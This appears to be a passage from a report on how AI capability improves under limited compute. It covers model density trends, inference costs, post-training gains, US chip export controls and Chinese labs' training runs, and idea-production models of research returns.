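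Density also grew about 50 per cent faster after the release of ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to greater investment and more good open models for researchers to build on. The exact rate depends on the choice of tests, and some developers include material resembling the test questions in their training data.

Factual knowledge does not follow this trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 questions, many of them about obscure places and researchers. If factual knowledge followed the densing law, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models, the estimated rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

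Benjamin and Lawrence reproduced an earlier version of the study. They found ambiguous or wrong answers in about 9 per cent of the questions and rejected Li's estimates of the size of commercial models, but the flat trend in factual recall remained after all their checks. They don't think the trend refutes the densing law for other abilities. They do consider the original densing law paper "very suspect", but left their reasons for a possible later post.

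A likely explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store the founding year of a university. Earlier experiments that Li cites found that models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The 27 billion parameters that fit on an RTX 4090 could then hold 7 to 14 gigabytes of facts, however good the training. Letting the model look things up would partly overcome this limit.

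### The falling price of an answer

Prices also reflect how much compute a model needs to run. Xiao and colleagues found that the price of a million tokens from a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold drop. But cheaper chips and competition between sellers also lower prices, and the price per token doesn't account for some models writing more tokens than others.

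In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove these effects. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark, which accounts for longer answers, and estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. Their main analysis kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

They then looked only at open-weight models. Any company can offer these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the hardware. Finally, they allowed for hardware getting 30 per cent cheaper each year at the same performance by dividing the yearly fall in price by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

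| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress accounts for the remaining gain of about threefold a year, with wide 90 per cent intervals that run from about 1.5-fold to between 7- and 8-fold. The result also depends on leaving out models that offered poor value. With every open model included, the hardware-adjusted cost of a given score on the science questions rose by about 18 per cent a year, although the interval includes a fall. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also optimise for other things, such as speed. The threefold figure is more relevant to someone choosing the cheapest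 adequate model for a fixed machine.

They compare their estimate with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to only about 1.8-fold a year.

The threefold rate is well below the 11-fold rate that the densing law implies. The two studies use different models and tests, and parameter counts don't reflect the length of the answers. Neither study holds training compute fixed.

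### Improvement after pre-training

Developers can improve a model without repeating its pre-training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed methods such as better prompts, access to tools and further training on selected examples. Most of these methods improved benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The further training typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

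Teaching models to reason at length before answering brought a larger gain. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that it improved models about as much as using ten times the pre-training compute would have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

On a fixed computer, however, reasoning makes each answer slower. Epoch AI found that the average output length of reasoning models was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. Long answers also take up memory, because the model stores data about all the text so far. At 20,000 tokens, this data can fill about 15 gigabytes, compared with 6 or 7 at 8,000 tokens. With 15 gigabytes taken up, an RTX 4090 would have room for only about 11 billion parameters instead of 27 billion.

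Better designs can reduce the memory a model needs for its notes on the input. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, needs 7 per cent as much of this memory as the company's V3.2 when the input is a million tokens long. It also needs 10 per cent as much computation to run at that length.

V4-Flash is also an unusually clean example of progress after pre-training. DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and an official version on 31 July. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the architecture was identical and the gains came entirely from post-training. The number of parameters did not change either.

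| Test | April preview | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 40 | 50 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a command line | 61.8% | 82.7% |
| DeepSWE, programming tasks | 7.3% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy on factual questions | 37% | 37% |

The index and factual results come from Artificial Analysis (2026). DeepSeek reported the other two itself, in the model description in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The index now uses different tests, so its scores aren't comparable with those of the graphics-card models. Factual accuracy did not change, which fits Li's finding that knowledge depends on a model's size.

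The July version used 12 per cent fewer tokens than the preview, so longer answers don't explain the improvement (Joos, 2026, *New Deepseek Flash model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna*). A compressed copy runs on a machine with 110 gigabytes of memory, so an owner of such a machine could have had the whole gain by downloading a new file. But three months is too short to establish a rate, especially since DeepSeek was still working on the preview.

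DeepSeek has not disclosed what it changed or how much compute the new training took. For the preview, it had trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding and distilled them into one. Hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating possible answers, so this training can take a lot of compute even though the finished model is no bigger.

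### Compute stored in small models

A small model can benefit from a great deal of computation done elsewhere. Jones found that his Hex networks needed less search during play when they had more training. Developers have put more training compute into language models in two main ways.

One reason models of a given size improve is that developers train them on more text. The ratio of training text to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows at the same rate. Recent models have learned from about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but a developer who wants a model to fit on a small computer has reason to train it for much longer.

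The other is distillation. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 26 in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of it trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, and this version scored 41. It needed no more memory than the original, but DeepSeek had to train R1 first.

Xiao and colleagues found that distillation and pruning, which removes parts of a network, usually produced models with a lower density than the larger originals. Only one of the compressed models they examined, Gemma 2 9B, had a higher density. Even so, a distilled model may be much better than one of the same size that learned without a teacher.

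None of these trends separates the effect of stored compute from that of better methods, but the effect of growth in training text can be roughly estimated. If extra text helps as much as other extra training compute, the average k from Ho and colleagues implies that a 3.1-fold yearly increase in text adds about 0.19 units of capability a year. That is about a third of the yearly rise in leading models' capability, which small models have roughly matched. Better data, better methods and stronger teachers would have to account for the rest. Their share may be larger, because extra text probably helps less once a small model has seen a lot of it.

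Under a cap on all compute, developers could still select better text, store parameters more compactly and improve post-training without making it longer. They could also make models run faster. V4-Flash, for example, comes with a small module that drafts several tokens for the full model to check at once. But developers could not indefinitely keep increasing the amount of text used to train small models, the size of reinforcement learning rounds or the size of teacher models.

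A cap on the size of single training runs would barely affect small models at first. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If the compute for each such run grew 3.1-fold a year, it would take more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. By then each run would need over 600 trillion tokens, so developers might run out of good text first. A cap on total compute would matter sooner, because small-model runs would compete with a company's other uses of compute.

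Developers could keep distilling existing models under either cap, but the returns would diminish. If the lag Epoch measured held, small models would match today's frontier models on most benchmarks within about a year. After that, there would be little left to copy except the factual knowledge that small models have no room to store, unless better methods produced stronger teacher models within the cap.

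## AI labs under chip restrictions

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have still built some of the world's best AI models, and many people cite them as proof that good engineering can make up for missing hardware. The best-known example is DeepSeek, which used only 2,048 chips to train V3, its December 2024 model. These companies come closest to showing what a serious AI developer does when it can't buy all the chips it wants. But their hardware wasn't held fixed, because the controls made chips scarce and expensive without setting how many each company had.

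### What the controls left available

The 2022 rule applied to chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept selling to China by slowing the links. Its H800 calculated as fast as the H100, the company's best chip at the time, but exchanged data with other chips at less than half the speed. In October 2023 the US government stopped sales of the H800 too, though Chinese companies could keep the ones they had bought. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has ample memory but calculates only about a seventh as fast as the H100.

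In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia sold none in China over the following three months, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 President Trump eased the restrictions, agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers.

The limits on shipping chips to China did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in data centres abroad. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, describes this as legal. The article reports that a US agency was mapping the practice by August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to it.

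A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the number DeepSeek used for V3. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence.

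Smuggling has supplied many more chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that chips equal in performance to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. They point out that China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Ordinary servers shipped through third countries would explain part of the gap, but the servers that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

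In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They attribute much of Huawei's difficulty to export controls, which cover advanced chips as well as the machines and memory needed to make them.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Its technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training and 2.788 million for all stages, which is about 57 days on 2,048 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

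6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The factor of 6 comes from two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Epoch AI lists a similar figure, 3.4 × 10²⁴.

V3 uses few parameters per token because it is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. If all 671 billion parameters had been used for every token, training would have taken 18 times as many operations. The actual saving is smaller, because a model without experts could match V3 with fewer than 671 billion parameters. The design also requires the chips to hold all the experts in memory and constantly send tokens to one another.

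DeepSeek saved memory by compressing the data that a model stores about earlier tokens as it writes. With V3's dimensions, the original transformer design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 is trained to compress them into 576 numbers and to recover what it needs later. For a document of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the stored data from about 400 gigabytes, the entire memory of five H800s, to about 7 gigabytes. Most competitors already used a simpler method to shrink this data, so DeepSeek's advantage over them was smaller than this reduction. The benefit comes mainly after pre-training, when each chip can serve more users at once.

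To save time and memory, DeepSeek did most of the heavy calculation with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 processes twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that one very large value didn't make thousands of others round to zero. It also kept running totals and some sensitive steps in higher precision. In tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss from 16-bit training.

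The H800's slow links caused a different problem. With the experts spread over many machines, V3's chips needed about as long to exchange data as to calculate. Doing these in turn would have left them waiting about half the time, so DeepSeek had each chip calculate with one batch of text while data for another was in transit. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage this traffic, and sent each token to experts on at most four machines.

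Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before V3, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million chip-hours to train on unrestricted H100s. Both companies averaged about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, though DeepSeek needed 8-bit numbers to reach that rate on its H800s. This suggests that some of DeepSeek's cleverest engineering only made up for chip restrictions that Meta didn't face. V3 used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's model because it required about one-eleventh as many operations.

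V3's training cost $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, a figure that became famous when DeepSeek's success shook the stock market in January 2025. DeepSeek said this figure excluded its earlier research and experiments.

### V4, LongCat and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) relays reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr, which attributed the long wait partly to moving DeepSeek's training software from Nvidia chips to Huawei's. The company also had a serious training failure in mid-2025, and it postponed work on generating images and other media because it lacked computing power and money.

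It isn't clear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. ChinaTalk reports that it used Nvidia chips. The hardware analyst Ryan Cunningham cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's Ascend chips, but notes that this could mean the less demanding stages after pre-training.

According to a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. For large training runs, however, Cunningham estimates that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, is equivalent to eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips.

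For training, the allocation would then be equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. If each GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, DeepSeek's Huawei chips alone had very roughly twice the training power of V3's cluster. Cunningham concludes that these chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, the stage that later improved V4-Flash so much, but that there is no evidence they were used for V4's pre-training.

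DeepSeek prepared V4 to run on Chinese chips. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk says the company adopted an open 4-bit number format that several Chinese chips can handle and wrote low-level code that is easier to adapt to other chips. But DeepSeek warned that it could serve only a limited number of requests to V4-Pro, the larger version, until Huawei's next chips arrived in volume.

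Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has provided stronger evidence that domestic chips can be used for pre-training. It reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses about 48 billion of them per token, and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates from these figures that training took 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times as much as V3. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar.

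Cunningham estimates that LongCat's run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. V3's pre-training took 111,000 chip-days. LongCat therefore needed 15 times as many chip-days for three times as much computation, so each domestic chip did about a fifth as much work per day as an H800. This comparison is rough because Cunningham had to assume how well Meituan used its chips. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run lasted or how much time it lost to failures.

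Like DeepSeek, Meituan designed its model, LongCat, around the hardware. LongCat includes a 135-billion-parameter lookup table for recurring patterns of tokens, similar in purpose to the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. In independent tests, LongCat performed close to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and below the leading models.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is closer to the frontier, but outsiders know less about its training. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion per token. Moonshot has not disclosed the size of the training dataset, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, as for LongCat, and estimated training compute at about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The standard formula gives slightly less, 2.2 × 10²⁵, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ if Moonshot used only 20 trillion tokens.

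The chips used for K3 are also uncertain. Cunningham thinks Moonshot still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important runs, and Stanciuc links K3 to chips rented abroad. Cunningham estimates that a run of this size would take 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips and about five days on 50,000 GB300s. These estimates predate K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, so they don't show whether the newer model used more compute.

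### The gap in capability and in compute

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models reached the same scores an average of 7 months later, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months.

The lag seemed shorter in early 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had surpassed five months earlier. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, although ChinaTalk thought the gap felt larger. Open models have also lagged by more on private benchmarks than on public ones.

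The lag may have begun to grow since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, but this was a forecast made just after the United States tightened its controls.

Measuring the gap in months can also make it look small. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

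The gap in compute is much harder to measure, because companies seldom disclose how many chips they have. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units at each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They inferred which chips were there from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

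Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares companies instead. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The various comparisons give quite different ratios:

| Comparison | US advantage |
|---|---|
| AI compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times |
| Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025, against MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined | Over 10 times |
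| Colossus 2, against Horinger | About 14 times |
| Compute produced by Nvidia in 2026, against Huawei | About 25 times |

The ratio for chip production is the largest because it excludes the Nvidia chips that reached China. The national ratio excludes the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* includes rented compute and projects that in 2027 the United States will have six to seven times as much compute as Chinese companies can use. If the US government strictly enforced its new rental rule, stopped smuggling and withdrew licences for the H200, the ratio would reach 12.

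### Did scarcity make the labs more efficient?

One common interpretation is that the shortage forced Chinese developers to find better methods. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute seem to support it:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
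| Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

R1 matched Grok 3 with almost 90 times less compute, but Grok 3 was unusually inefficient even for an American model. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b make a fairer comparison, since they came out within weeks of each other and took about the same training compute. Qwen3 scored 5 points higher. However, OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to need little compute to run. It uses only about 5 billion parameters per token, compared with Qwen3's 22 billion, so its score doesn't show the best OpenAI could have done with that much training compute.

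Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* suggests that scarce compute could help innovation, because a company whose training runs are small loses less when one fails and so can try riskier designs. DeepSeek's compressed attention memory is one such design. But companies with more compute can run more experiments, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks companies with less compute are, if anything, likely to innovate more slowly.

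The training compute of DeepSeek's models rose by only about 5 per cent between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December, while their score rose from 139.3 to 144.6, or about half a point a month. From April to November of that year, the leading American score rose from 146.8 to 154.0, or about a point a month. DeepSeek got more from nearly the same training compute, but it improved at only about half the pace of companies that could also make their training runs bigger.

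Each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so the rates are very rough. Still, Ho and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, estimating that capability at constant training compute rises just over half as fast as the frontier. DeepSeek would probably have improved faster than that if scarcity had made it exceptionally inventive.

### How far behind should a tenfold gap put a lab?

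The opposite interpretation is that Chinese models lag because compute still limits what their developers can do. A lag of seven months is consistent with this, even though some of these companies have a tenth as much compute as their rivals. The estimates from Ho and colleagues imply that a large gap in compute should put a developer only months behind.

In their formula, a lab with R times less training compute and equally good methods loses k ln R units of capability. The frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year, so the lag in years should be

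lag = (k ln R) / 0.55

With the average k of 0.168, a tenfold compute gap corresponds to 0.39 units, or about eight months. A k of 0.12 would give six months and a k of 0.20 would give ten. Chinese labs' average lag of seven months falls within this range, and is about what one would expect if they had a tenth of the leaders' compute and used it about as well.

The formula also implies that doubling the compute gap adds only about two and a half months to the lag. On this estimate, Rhodium's strict scenario, in which the American advantage in 2027 rises from 6 to 12 times, would lengthen the lag from under seven months to about nine. The calculation treats a gap in total compute as a gap in training compute, and it assumes that the frontier keeps its recent pace. If the leaders speed up, the same compute gap produces a shorter lag in months but the same gap in capability. A shorter lag in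 2026 is therefore possible even if the compute gap did not narrow.

Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called a shortage of chips a major constraint. But Chinese developers would probably lag behind US companies to some extent even without export controls, because they have less money to spend. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Whatever the reason for the shortage, the lag is evidence about the effect of having less compute, but it doesn't show how much of the shortage the controls caused.

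### Borrowed ideas and borrowed outputs

The calculation assumes that a lab with less compute has methods as good as the leaders'. Chinese labs could come close to matching those methods partly because they didn't have to discover everything themselves. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies released their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

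Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A company that immediately understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. American companies can also learn from Chinese ones by reading DeepSeek's papers.

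Copying a model's abilities is more one-sided. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and supports tighter chip controls. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way. In an earlier experiment, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models.

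Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If the reduction were threefold, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute would perform as if it had almost a third. By the formula above, it would be four to five months behind instead of eight. The observed lags don't show whether this happened, because the uncertainty in k is nearly as large as the effect.

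Distillation has limits even for a company that can get all the outputs it wants. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 62 per cent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 34 per cent. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks probably also has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Leading developers can also keep their best models private. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that American AI companies moved to block distillation in November 2026, the same month the government acted against smuggling and overseas rental.

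Both kinds of borrowing depended on companies whose compute was growing quickly. If compute had been capped for everyone, the labs that pioneered reasoning models would have run fewer experiments to develop them, and no lab would have had a better-equipped rival to copy.

### Compute that kept growing

The restricted labs' compute also grew. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Inner Mongolian site at the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August 2026. The site may not be typical of China, and Epoch projects that its growth will slow, reaching 141,000 by early 2028. Training runs grew too. If Cunningham's estimate is right, Kimi K3 took about seven times as much training compute as DeepSeek's V3 had about 19 months earlier.

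Epoch AI guesses that the gap in compute between American and Chinese labs has stayed about the same, which would explain why the gap in capability has not changed much either. If the ratio is constant, both sides' compute is growing at the same rate. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 20 months if both grew fourfold a year. In that case the restrictions delay the lab, whereas a fixed cap on its compute would keep it from ever reaching that level.

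The published cost of a single model leaves out research, so this growth is easy to overlook. Cunningham thinks the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model like K3. DeepSeek's training runs stayed about the same size in 2025, but the company has not published how much compute it used for research that year.

The models of 2026 would have been hard to produce with 2024 hardware. At the speed V3's cluster achieved, pre-training would have occupied all 2,048 chips for five and a half months for LongCat and about 13 months for Kimi K3, leaving none for experiments or serving users.

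## Progress when research compute is capped too

The chip restrictions did not freeze research compute, and nobody has documented a chess project, solver company or AI lab that kept improving its software for years while its research compute stayed constant. Estimates of progress under such a cap come from models of the research process that economists fit to past data, nearly all of it from years when research effort was growing.

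### From research effort to efficiency

The idea-production model goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. They assume that

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

where A is the efficiency of the software, I is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort means twice the pace. If λ is 0.5, it means only 1.4 times the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same effort achieves only half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

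Steady progress therefore takes growing effort. The return to research is the ratio r = λ/β. In the long run, each doubling of effort brings r doublings of efficiency. If r is 1, a field has to triple its effort every year to keep tripling its efficiency. If effort stops growing, efficiency still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Effort has several ingredients. Cunningham and colleagues, in their economic model of self-improving AI, combine human researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments. They weight the growth of each ingredient by its share of research spending:

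growth of effort = (people's share × growth of people) + (AI labour's share × growth of AI labour) + (experiments' share × growth of experiments)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so a tripling counts as ln 3, or about 1.10. Each ingredient is weighted by its share of the budget. This assumes that a company shifts money towards whichever ingredient adds the most progress per dollar, until an extra dollar adds the same progress wherever it is spent. Real companies may misjudge this, and the budget shares are largely unknown.

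### Returns in chess, solvers and machine learning

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of effort | Return to research | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day on Fishtest | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Image recognition | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
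| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals. The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a system needs, rather than how much computation.

Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of tests on Fishtest, its volunteer testing network. More testing went with faster progress, but Erdil and colleagues call the evidence weak, partly because a project that is going well may attract more testing.

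Chess is also the only one of the five fields where effort is measured by a kind of research compute, so it allows a rough estimate of the effect of a freeze. Stockfish's efficiency grew by about 55 per cent a year while the number of tests grew by 23 per cent a year. With the fitted exponents (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), efficiency would grow about 4.5-fold over the next five years if the number of tests were held constant, compared with about ninefold at the old pace. The same exponents imply that progress would eventually slow to about 19 per cent a year even if testing kept growing as before. The Stockfish project's own figures for 2021 to 2024 show no such slowdown, which is a reason to doubt the fit.

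For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement. The SAT estimate looks too high because it assumes that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, a rate inferred from Fichte and colleagues' finding that software had helped at least as much as hardware. The contest results that Grace collected suggest a doubling about every three years, which would lower the return by roughly a third.

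Measuring research effort by the number of authors also leaves out the computers they used. Image recognition researchers had far better machines in 2022 than in 2012, and the estimate counts whatever those machines contributed as the authors' work. If research compute stopped growing, the same growth in the number of authors would probably produce less progress.

A more basic difficulty is that effort and efficiency usually rise together. Erdil and colleagues show this with data on the whole US economy, where the number of researchers and productivity both climbed steadily from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated that, for estimating λ and β separately, 67 years of data are only about as informative as three. The data can't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Such data can give a reasonable estimate of the ratio r if one assumes that research matters,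 but how quickly progress slows after effort stops growing depends on β itself.

### The compute that discoveries needed

Experiments take up most of the compute at the AI companies for which estimates exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90 per cent went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3 are similar.

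A company with that split and a fixed compute total could double the size of its final runs by cutting the compute for its other work by a ninth. Making the final runs ten times as large would leave no compute for experiments.

These shares show how much compute companies use when it is plentiful, which may be more than they need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute individual discoveries need. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, added up the compute used in the experiments that the original paper reported.

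Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a machine less than a tenth as fast as one H100. DeepSeek could have repeated them about 80,000 times with the compute it used to train V3. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

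Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. About half would have been possible if each developer had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to eight H100s. Barnett concluded that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is good evidence that a field can make important discoveries with modest machines, but it doesn't show that progress would have continued at close to its old pace. The totals omit failed experiments, earlier work that each discovery built on, and later tests at larger scale. Barnett also gives every innovation equal weight, although the transformer mattered far more than most of the others. The list covers only pre-training methods that open models used.

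The experiments have also been getting bigger. Among innovations that took a significant number of operations to develop, the total per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ operations in 2028, and V3's training compute would then be enough for only about three such projects. Some of this growth may have occurred because compute was plentiful, not because the experiments required it. Barnett expects researchers under a cap to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

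### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Even with experiments fixed, a company could hire more researchers to plan them better. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, σ. If σ is zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. If σ is below 1, whichever is scarcer eventually limits progress. If σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

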